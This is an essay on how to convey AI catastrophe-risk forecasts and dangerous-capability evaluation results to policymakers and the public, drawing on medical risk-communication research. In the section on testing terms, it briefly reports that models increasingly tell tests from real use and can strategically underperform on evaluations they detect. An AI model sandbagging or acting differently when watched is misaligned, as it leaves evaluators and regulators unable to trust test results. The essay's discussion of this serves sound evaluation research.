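# How to communicate AI risk estimates and evaluation uncertainty to policymakers and the public

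## What has to be communicated, and why medicine is the comparison

AI risk communication means telling people how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, and how much tests of those systems can establish. The audience includes ministers, regulators and newspaper readers, few of whom have ever run such a test or made such a forecast. Doctors have had a similar problem for much longer, since they tell patients the chance of a disease or a side effect and explain screening results that are sometimes wrong. The main reason to start from medicine is that researchers have published hundreds of experiments on how patients and other lay people read those numbers.

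Some of the messages are risk estimates, which are stated probabilities that a defined harm happens within a defined period. "2% by 2050" means little until someone names the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defined the harm as a global catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and at 5% if it is rapid.

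Other messages report the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The typical sentence is "the model did not show the capability", but sometimes developers can say only that they "could not rule out" the capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who want such weapons. Both phrases may describe the same test scores, but readers will probably take the first as reassurance and the second as a warning.

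Developers publish these results in safety reports, press releases and system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A developer's safety team has to compare the result with a threshold, the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) puts setting that threshold before designing the individual tests. A regulator has to judge whether the result supports the company's claims. A minister has to decide whether to act on thin evidence or wait for better. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and delay can leave society exposed. Most newspaper readers have no such decision to make, but they need a sound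 idea of how large the risk is and how much anyone knows about it.

Estimates often reach those readers without some of the definitions and assumptions behind them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Assuming business as usual, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Axios' story on the study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), opened with a "one-in-five chance" that, within five years, AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. That sentence omits the financial-loss criterion and the business-as-usual assumption.

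### Testing terms in medicine and in AI

A medical screening test and a dangerous-capability evaluation both sort cases into flagged and cleared, and both get some wrong. The vocabulary of medical testing therefore applies to AI evaluations almost unchanged.

| Term | Definition | Screening test for a disease | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | The group of people, models or situations that a probability is about | For example, adults over 50 without symptoms | For example, new models from leading developers, before release |
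| Base rate | How common the condition is among the cases tested, before any result is known | Share of the people screened who have the disease | Share of the models tested that have the capability |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the condition that the test detects | Share of ill people who test positive | Share of capable models that reach the danger threshold |
| Miss (false negative) | A case with the condition that the test fails to detect | An ill person with a negative result | A capable model that scores below the threshold |
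| False-alarm rate | Share of cases without the condition that the test wrongly flags; one minus the specificity | Share of healthy people who test positive | Share of harmless models that reach the threshold anyway |
| Predictive value | Positive: share of flagged cases that have the condition. Negative: share of cleared cases that do not | Share of positive results that are right; share of negative results that are right | Share of "dangerous" verdicts that are right; share of "not shown" verdicts that are right |

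People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the positive predictive value, though the two can differ widely. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes software that watches videos of surgery and confirms that the surgeon has reached a required safety view. The researchers capped the false-alarm rate, which is the share of inadequate videos that the software wrongly confirms. On the test set, the software gave 5.0 confirmations per 100 videos, of which 2.3 were false. Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong despite the strict cap, because the predictive value also depends on the base rate and the sensitivity.

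Statistics cannot determine whether a false alarm or a miss is worse. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (2025) prioritizes sensitivity on the ground that a missed diagnosis is always worse than an unnecessary test. The developers who added safeguards because they could not rule out a capability made much the same choice, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a possible miss. But the harm from a false alarm is harder to assess in AI than in HIV screening. For instance, Bengio and colleagues note that acting against users flagged by monitoring can hinder beneficial safety research.

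The reference class is the term speakers most often omit. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues describe a patient on the antidepressant fluoxetine who hears of a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. She may think that 30% of her own sexual encounters will go badly, but the figure is the share of patients on the drug who have a problem. People can misread AI figures in the same way. The harm rate Kaur analyses is the rate of harmful outputs per prompt under one scoring rule, while the base rate in the table is a share of models. "1%" could mean either, and the two have very different consequences.

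The comparison with medicine is weakest for sensitivity. To measure it, medical researchers need people whose disease a better examination has confirmed, but evaluators rarely have a set of models whose true capabilities they know. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other help that testers used to draw out the model's best performance. It cites the evaluation organisation Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. A test can therefore miss a capability because the set-up was weak. It can also miss one because of the model's own behaviour, a problem that blood tests don't have. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and Kaur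 points out that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect.

### What counts as a good message

Communicating a correct number can succeed in some ways and fail in others, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes. Understanding is whether readers can find the number, remember it, compare it with others and calculate with it. Perceived size is how large the risk seems to them, and researchers often measure worry alongside it. Trust is whether they find the information credible. Behaviour is what they do, or say they intend to do. Two readers can both remember "5%" correctly, for example, while one thinks the risk is negligible and the other loses sleep over it.

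These outcomes can conflict. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, report that relative differences ("five times as likely") affect people's intentions, and how effective they think an action would be, more than a pair of before-and-after probabilities does. But people do basic calculations more accurately from absolute probabilities. Bonner and colleagues report a similar conflict for evaluative labels, which mark a number as good or bad. These labels can improve people's general sense of how uncertain something is but still lead them to choices that conflict with their values.

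The Forecasting Research Institute published its catastrophe forecasts in both relative and absolute form. Its headline is a "roughly 5x" increase in risk between slow and rapid AI progress, and the text beneath gives the risks as 1% and 5% respectively. If the medical finding applies here, which is an inference, readers will want action more when they see the multiple but reason better about the risk when they see the two percentages. The multiple also depends on the date. For catastrophe by 2030, the experts' figures are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, which is more than a twelvefold increase but less than one percentage point.

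A communicator has to decide what the message should achieve. Patient decision aids (leaflets and websites that help a patient choose between treatments) aim for informed choice, so Bonner and colleagues warn against formats that nudge people toward one option. A public warning may have a different aim, which makes such formats tempting. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the general public gave 35%. Someone who wanted to close that gap could pick a format that makes any risk look bigger, which would raise the public's estimate but might not improve its understanding.

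### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

The Making Numbers Meaningful review, published in 2025 by a team led by Jessica Ancker and Brian Zikmund-Fisher, brings together most of what researchers know about these trade-offs. It covers experiments that compared at least two ways of presenting the same health numbers to patients or other lay people and measured the effect. The team's search, which ended in 2020, found 316 articles on probabilities.

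The Making Numbers Meaningful team's main innovation was to split each study into findings, each combining a task, a comparison of formats and an outcome. Earlier reviewers had struggled because one study measured recall, another worry and a third treatment choice, and the results seemed to conflict. The task is what the reader has to do with the numbers: judge one probability, judge the difference between two, follow a trend over time, or put several together, such as a drug's benefits and its harms. Suppose a study compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some shaded) with one another, and measures recall, the ability to pick the best treatment, and the choice people make. Three comparisons and three outcomes give nine findings. The team can then answer narrow questions, such as whether a given format changes the perceived size of a single risk.

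Expert reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and the team graded the evidence behind each general statement as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. A "strong" grade required at least two credible findings, at least one of them highly credible, with a large majority pointing the same way. The team graded the evidence as insufficient when significant results pointed in opposite directions.

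Researchers know a fair amount about what makes a risk look larger or smaller, but much less about what makes people understand it, believe it or act on it, which are usually the aims of an AI briefing. For tasks with a single probability, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) lists 282 findings on perceived probability and feelings, 67 on behaviour or intentions, and only 16 on trust. *Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), the companion article on comprehension, draws on 218 findings and rates most of the evidence weak or insufficient.

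Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) conclude that "no communication format is best at achieving all outcomes" and that none is superior across all tasks. An earlier review of 91 studies, *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), also identified no best format, but only because the studies differed too much to establish one. Under the stronger 2025 conclusion, better-matched studies would still not produce a single best format, because the ranking changes with the goal. A fixed format for every AI risk number would therefore not be best for every goal.

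In early 2025, the team was still preparing its article on how to work out what a positive or negative test means, a separate task that it classifies as "Bayesian" synthesis. This gap matters especially for evaluation results. The evidence for using natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group that keep the base rate visible, therefore has to come from other studies.

### Where the comparison with medicine gives out

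The review team excluded studies of professional audiences. Its findings come from patients, students, people from jury pools and members of online panels, so applying them to a minister's adviser or a regulator's technical staff is an inference. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* fills a little of the gap. It maps 80 studies and other documents on communication with the public or with health managers, and lists strategies that seem promising, including using natural frequencies rather than percentages and absolute rather than relative risks. However, it is a scoping review, so it surveys the existing literature and does not set out to establish whether the strategies work.

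The team also considered only health topics. A patient reading about a drug is usually concerned with their own body and can take the drug or refuse it, whereas someone reading about an AI catastrophe shares the risk with everyone else and can do little about it alone. That difference could change how worried people feel and what they do, even if it doesn't change their arithmetic. Even within medicine, *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication* (Schapira, 2025) suggests that a person in cancer treatment may respond to a format differently from a healthy person considering a hypothetical illness.

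A deeper difference is where the numbers come from. The figure in a leaflet that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes each year comes from following such people and counting cases. Bonner and colleagues defend frequencies partly because the format reflects how researchers derive the estimate. The 5% from the Forecasting Research Institute is the middle of a set of expert opinions about a scenario. Writing it as "5 in 100" would suggest that someone had counted AI catastrophes, which nobody has done.

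Some medical estimates rest on expert opinion, though, and some AI figures rest on counts. For example, a tester can give a model hundreds of prompts and count the harmful answers. Kaur finds current benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, whose underlying rates remain "contested and largely unmeasured". Drug regulation had a similar problem when early approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the requirement for trials with enough statistical power to support that claim. The medical comparison is therefore soundest for frequent, countable AI failures and weakest for the catastrophes that dominate public debate.

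How well a medical finding transfers probably also depends on the outcome measured. People's ability to compare two percentages should be similar whether the percentages describe strokes or cyberattacks. Trust and behaviour, however, depend on who is speaking and what the audience can do about the risk. Schapira makes a similar point about transfer between patient groups, and adds that the review found too few studies of trust and behaviour change.

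## Working out what kind of number an AI risk estimate is

A medical risk figure, such as the yearly chance of diabetes among people with pre-diabetes, specifies an event, a period and a group, and is based on a count of cases. AI risk estimates rarely include all of this. Before choosing a format for one, a briefing writer has to establish what event the number refers to, over what period, who estimated it, and whether it is based on counts, a model or judgement. Rewriting 10% as "1 in 10" doesn't add any of this information if it is missing.

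### Event, period, source and basis

The requirement for a defined event and a deadline comes from research on forecasting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, noticed that pundits avoided accountability because their forecasts were so vague. He responded by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a date for checking it. The best-known AI risk number, "P(doom)" (short for "probability of doom"), often has neither. It usually means one person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but people also use it for lesser disasters.

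If a forecast has a condition, that condition is part of what is being forecast. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The panel's median for 2100, with no condition, is also 5%. Someone who copies "5%" into a briefing note without the condition and the date will not be able to tell later which forecast it was.

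*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives useful examples of what a risk estimate can be based on. An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from counts of past accidents among similar drivers. For asteroids, scientists combine counts with a model. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between an impact's size and its frequency to extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. An AI catastrophe has no record of past cases and no tested theory, so the forecaster has to use judgement, considering whatever seems relevant and then choosing a number.

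Even careful researchers can mislabel their own numbers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a mistake in an earlier report from the same expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" would best describe AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts to predict a vote, namely what percentage of the panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. In titotal's worked example, someone who personally puts rapid progress at 23% could correctly predict that 35% of the panel will vote for it, because some panellists would pick "rapid" even if progress turned out to be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings stood, which titotal does not dispute. But at least one respondent admitted misreading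 the question, so it is hard to know what the 23% measures.

### Four current figures side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes, and compared their forecasts with the expert panel's. The other two figures in the table come from individuals at the AI developer Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave one on stage in September 2025, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, posted the other on X a year later.

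| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Who estimated it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median of AI experts, May–June 2026 | Judgement |
| AIRO | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, with AI as the proximate cause | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median of four AI models, 10 September 2026 | Judgement, by AI models |
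| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | One person, September 2025 | Judgement |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade, so to September 2036 | One person, September 2026 | Judgement |

Every entry in the last column is a judgement, including AIRO's 0.47%, although it looks like the result of a calculation. AIRO's forecasts come from language models, which answer a question about probability without simulating how catastrophes happen. The second decimal place probably comes from averaging the middle two of the four forecasts. The institute takes the forecasts seriously because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions, on the institute's ForecastBench test. AIRO figures also need a date, because the dashboard updates regularly. Harford's column, published in October, gives the 2050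 figure as less than 5%, and a reader cannot tell whether the forecast had changed or Harford made a mistake.

The figures in the table range from 0.3% to 25%, and much of that spread comes from comparing answers to different questions. The period alone has a large effect. The expert panel's median for the same event is about seventeen times higher for 2100 than for 2030, and AIRO's rises from 0.01% within twelve months to 12.3% by 2100. The choice of event matters even more. For 2050, the same experts gave 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 62% for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

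The low damage threshold also explains most of the apparent alarm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, about seventy times the expert panel's 0.3% for AI catastrophe by the same year. Someone could consistently hold both views, because a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic in the study, whereas the panel's event requires more than 800 million deaths.

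Estimates also depend on who gives them. For 2050, AIRO's median is three times the expert panel's, though the institute calls the two questions similar rather than identical, so wording may explain part of the gap. The four AI models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Human groups can differ more. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an extreme case, in which a group of concerned experts gave 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.12%. That study had only 22 participants, and the organisers recruited them because they disagreed, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be but is weak evidence of how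 far apart they usually are.

Hubinger and the expert panel disagree about AI itself, and a briefing should present this as a real disagreement. Different definitions do not explain his higher figure. If AI kills all humans, it also kills more than a tenth of them, so his probability for the panel's event must be at least as high as his probability for extinction. That makes it at least five times the panel's median of 2%, even though his forecast ends in 2036 and the panel's runs to 2050. Putting both forecasts on the same dates would widen the gap.

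Amodei's 25% cannot be placed on the same scale at all, because nobody knows what would count as "really, really badly".

### How paraphrases changed the numbers

Amodei gave the 25% at a conference in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These leave no room for a mixed outcome, so he was probably giving a rough sense of the odds rather than forecasting defined events. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's quoted words do not mention extinction, and the article gives no time period for his estimate.

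A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute opened its AIRO announcement by saying that Amodei had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", and linked to that Axios story. The institute's own forecasts have exact definitions, but here it added a time frame that the story doesn't contain, and attributed to Amodei a prediction of extinction, which appears only in Axios' explanation of the question. Its reading has some support, since the question was about p(doom), but other people understood the exchange more loosely. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reproduced a post that described the question as whether AI "ends in disaster", and took the answer to include badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems". Amodei's estimate is far above the expert panel's if he meant extinction, but the two may be compatible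 if he meant any very bad outcome, including ones that kill few people.

Wright reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) that Amodei has elsewhere given a range of 10% to 25%, with p(doom) defined as the probability that all humankind is exterminated. A briefing that quotes Amodei should therefore give the occasion and his exact words. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) did this a year after the interview, in no more space than a paraphrase would have taken.

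Hubinger's post was more precise, but writers still misstated its time frame within days. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said of the chance, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes both sentences correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026), almost certainly about the same figure, has the wrong date in its headline, and its summary adds that the odds of humans still existing by 2030 are almost 90%.

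That mistake more than doubles the estimate. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance over ten years would mean roughly a 4% chance by the end of 2030. By Hubinger's reasoning, the chance by then would probably be lower, because he is concerned about systems that do not exist yet.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, keeps the decade time frame but drops the "greater than", which turns a minimum into a best estimate. Someone who privately believes 40% could truthfully say "over 10%". Maxwell's summary also adds a condition missing from Hubinger's sentence, "without proper safeguards", which makes the claim less alarming. The summary does usefully mention that Hubinger considers current risks low.

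### The dispute over giving a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe in public policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise. Their political argument is that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and users who lose out can ask why, and a sceptic doesn't have to accept "forecasters said 10%" as a reason. This seems right, and it applies even if the 10% is correct. But it only rules out basing a policy on the number alone, so a minister can still hear the estimate and ask for the reasoning behind it.

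Narayanan and Kapoor argue on statistical grounds that nobody can find out which forecasters to trust. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first forecaster was 95% likely to come out ahead on the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

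That total is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the total would be about 80,000, by a rough calculation under the same assumptions. AI forecasters could conceivably answer that many, though no human could. But a good record on tens of thousands of ordinary unlikely events would still not show that a forecaster can judge the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, because none of those events resembles it.

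Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers or take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to guess high. An upward bias is plausible, but a briefing writer can't use these arguments to work out how much to subtract.

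The fullest reply is Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman, who discloses that she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that critics who call a risk "negligible" are also forecasting, but less clearly. With numbers, she says, two people can see where they differ. In her example, one person puts AI extinction at one in a million and a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Another puts extinction at 10%, already expects such an attack, and would barely change the estimate if it happened.

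The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. This partly supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily a thoughtful person can give precise numbers that contradict each other, and most published p(doom) figures come without the intermediate steps needed to check them.

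Her best evidence is a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Two days before the jump to 70%, one news outlet ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts showed the rising danger more clearly than the headlines did. However, this is one favourable case, and the question resolved within three months. Extinction forecasts get no such feedback, and Harford notes that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to check them.

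The accountability argument therefore works best for smaller and nearer events. Hickman proposes tracking who is consistently wrong about short-term AI developments, and Harford likes that AIRO also covers losses small enough to observe, which might be informative about larger ones. That is uncertain because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Hickman herself says that much of the value for policymakers is in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the details of the p(doom) distribution matter less. Harford gives a business example of the same problem, in which planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether mainframes would supply it.

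Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, accepts much of the case against using such numbers in policy but strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because looser rules would do more harm overall. She expects that if governments acted more readily on speculative claims, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. But strict rules also cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay with AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

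The example is weaker support for p(doom) than it first appears, because Arrhenius worked from measurements of how gases absorb heat. His estimate would count as a model on the checklist. Cotra's distinction is still useful to a briefing writer, because a claim can be worth telling a minister about without being established enough to justify a law. The writer should make clear which kind of claim the briefing contains. Cotra hopes for faster research, so that AI risk moves from speculation to something scientists can agree on.

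Two essays from autumn 2026 focus on how listeners interpret an estimate rather than what the forecaster means by it. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume the kind of expertise and evidence epidemiologists had during COVID-19, such as earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) makes the point more carefully. Most probabilities that people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners reasonably assume that an expert's number does too. In Valentine's hypothetical example, a client is told that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and would be angry to learn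 later that the financial adviser had guessed, even if the adviser had been sincere.

Neither essay offers data on what listeners believe, so the claim is a plausible guess until someone tests it. An easy test would be to show people the same 10% with and without the words "this is my judgement" and ask where they think it came from. The 2026 Axios story describes a similar mismatch, based on a reporter's impression, in which people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a 10% chance of a plane crash.

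Gold proposes warning people without giving a number. This avoids false precision but hides differences between estimates. The median panellist, at 0.3% by 2030, and Hubinger, at over 10% within a decade, could both say that AI poses "serious risks", and a minister would not learn that they disagree. Leaving out the number can also look evasive when the minister asks how likely the harm is. Valentine lists several alternatives, including vague words, survey results and declining to answer, and admits that each has drawbacks. In the only one that keeps the speaker's own number, the speaker first explains that there are no good models and that researchers disagree on background assumptions. Valentine worries that such an explanation "does not usually survive being quoted out of context".

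On balance, the objections are stronger against unlabelled numbers than against numbers in general. An expert who has an estimate should probably give it if the audience needs to know how worried the expert is, although some experts may prefer to say how plausible the outcome seems instead of giving a single probability. A policy should not be based on the estimate alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, came close to the right way of giving an estimate in a BBC interview that Harford quotes. He called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

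### A labelling rule

The study of 272 experts has a good label for its own results. A footnote explains that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Few journalists will carry a footnote into a story, though, and the history of Hubinger's post suggests that even words next to the number can disappear. So the label should be as hard to remove as possible:

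**Put the event, the end date, whose estimate it is, and the word "count", "model" or "judgement" in the same sentence as the percentage. Give the main reason for the estimate straight afterwards.**

An end date such as "by September 2036" is safer than "within the next decade" because readers don't have to work out the date themselves. If the estimate comes from a panel, the source should include the type of respondent and whether the figure is a median. An editor can still cut half of the sentence. It would also be sensible to show a draft to a few people and ask them to repeat the claim.

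Hubinger's post can serve as an example. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news item, reports the reasoning that went with it: he considers the risk from current models low, and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, a problem for which Anthropic has not found a solution. A version that follows the rule might read:

> I personally put the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. The risk from today's models is low. I am worried about future systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities, because my company has not yet found a way to make such systems safe. Many experts think the danger is smaller. In a survey in mid-2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity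 by 2050.

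## Stating a single risk in words, percentages or frequencies

Even a fully labelled estimate can take several forms. A report could also describe the expert panel's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as "very unlikely", "20 in 1,000", "1 in 50" or "nearly seven times the chance by 2030". Each version is defensible, but they can give readers quite different ideas of how large the risk is.

### Words or numbers

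Doctors often use verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases for a probability, such as "rare" or "low risk". In one survey, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests with patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), which cites that survey, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret verbal probabilities and whether they like them. The table gives results for four of the review's 145 terms.

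| Term | Average interpretation | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% |

One person's "rare" can therefore be more probable than another person's "common". Official definitions don't solve this. The European Commission's guideline for drug leaflets uses "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average lay interpretation is at least a hundred times too high. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of answers fell outside the official range for the term.

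The hundredfold figure probably overstates the problem. A scale from 0% to 100% leaves little room for answers below 1%, and a few very high answers pull up an average. Andreadis and colleagues mention one study, excluded from their averages, that offered breast cancer patients only options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% of the women chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". But other experiments avoid this difficulty by giving some people the word and others the matching number. Ancker and colleagues assessed 12 highly credible findings of this type on the Commission's terms, and overall, people found the risk larger or more worrying when it was given in words than in numbers.

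The Commission's scale would also be unsuitable for AI risks. It calls any side effect with a probability between 1% and 10% "common", so it would describe a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening as "common".

Most readers want numbers, even though writers may choose words to spare them the arithmetic. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, a majority preferred numbers, either alone or alongside words.

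Professional forecasters misunderstand each other's words too. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65–35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

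Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned odds to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. He wanted "possible" used only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never with an adjective such as "serious". That rule would suit reports on dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer who "could not rule out" a capability is calling it possible in Kent's sense, and "a serious possibility" would imply odds that the tests didn't provide. However, Kent never got his colleagues to adopt the whole chart, and he picked the numbers without studying how readers understood the phrases.

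Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a lexicon (a list of phrases with fixed numerical ranges) from readers' interpretations. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. They then averaged the ratings to draw a curve for each phrase. They set the border between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed, so that each phrase covered the numbers it described better than any other phrase did.

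They then tested the lexicon on 27 British analysts who had not helped to build it. On average, 79% of their interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 53% for the official American lexicon and 56% for the British one. The method worked less well with the public. For a similar lexicon of climate phrases, built from Americans' answers, 50% of British and 45% of Australian interpretations fell within the ranges. The figures were much lower, 27% and 25%, for the official lexicon of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which participants could look up as they read.

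An AI developer or a safety institute could easily copy this method for phrases it uses often. But a lexicon would be of little use for forecasts of catastrophe, and numbers are clearly better, because these forecasts all fall at the bottom of the scale. In Ho and colleagues' climate lexicon, "very unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 15%. The phrase would apply equally to the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, its 5% by 2100 and an estimate just above 10%, like the minimum Evan Hubinger gave for human extinction within a decade.

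Ho and colleagues recommend combining a phrase with a number when the evidence is too weak for a number alone, but it is unclear whether the phrase helps. Ancker and colleagues found inconsistent results, including one highly credible finding that adding a word to a "1 in X" figure made the risk seem larger. A briefing that uses both should put the number first and should avoid saying "low risk" without a number in the summary, since many people will read only that part.

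### Percentages, "X in 100" and "1 in X"

A risk seems equally large to readers whether it is stated as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". Ancker and colleagues found no difference in any of the five studies that compared the two cleanly. The 1-in-X format, which fixes the numerator at one, often makes a risk seem larger. In 16 of 22 findings, the risk seemed larger or more worrying as "1 in X" than in another format, and the other six showed no such effect. These counts don't measure the size of the effect, but using 1-in-X is one of only three changes of presentation with moderate or strong evidence that they influence what people do or intend to do. The other two are adding anecdotes and switching between the chance of a good outcome and the chance of a bad one.

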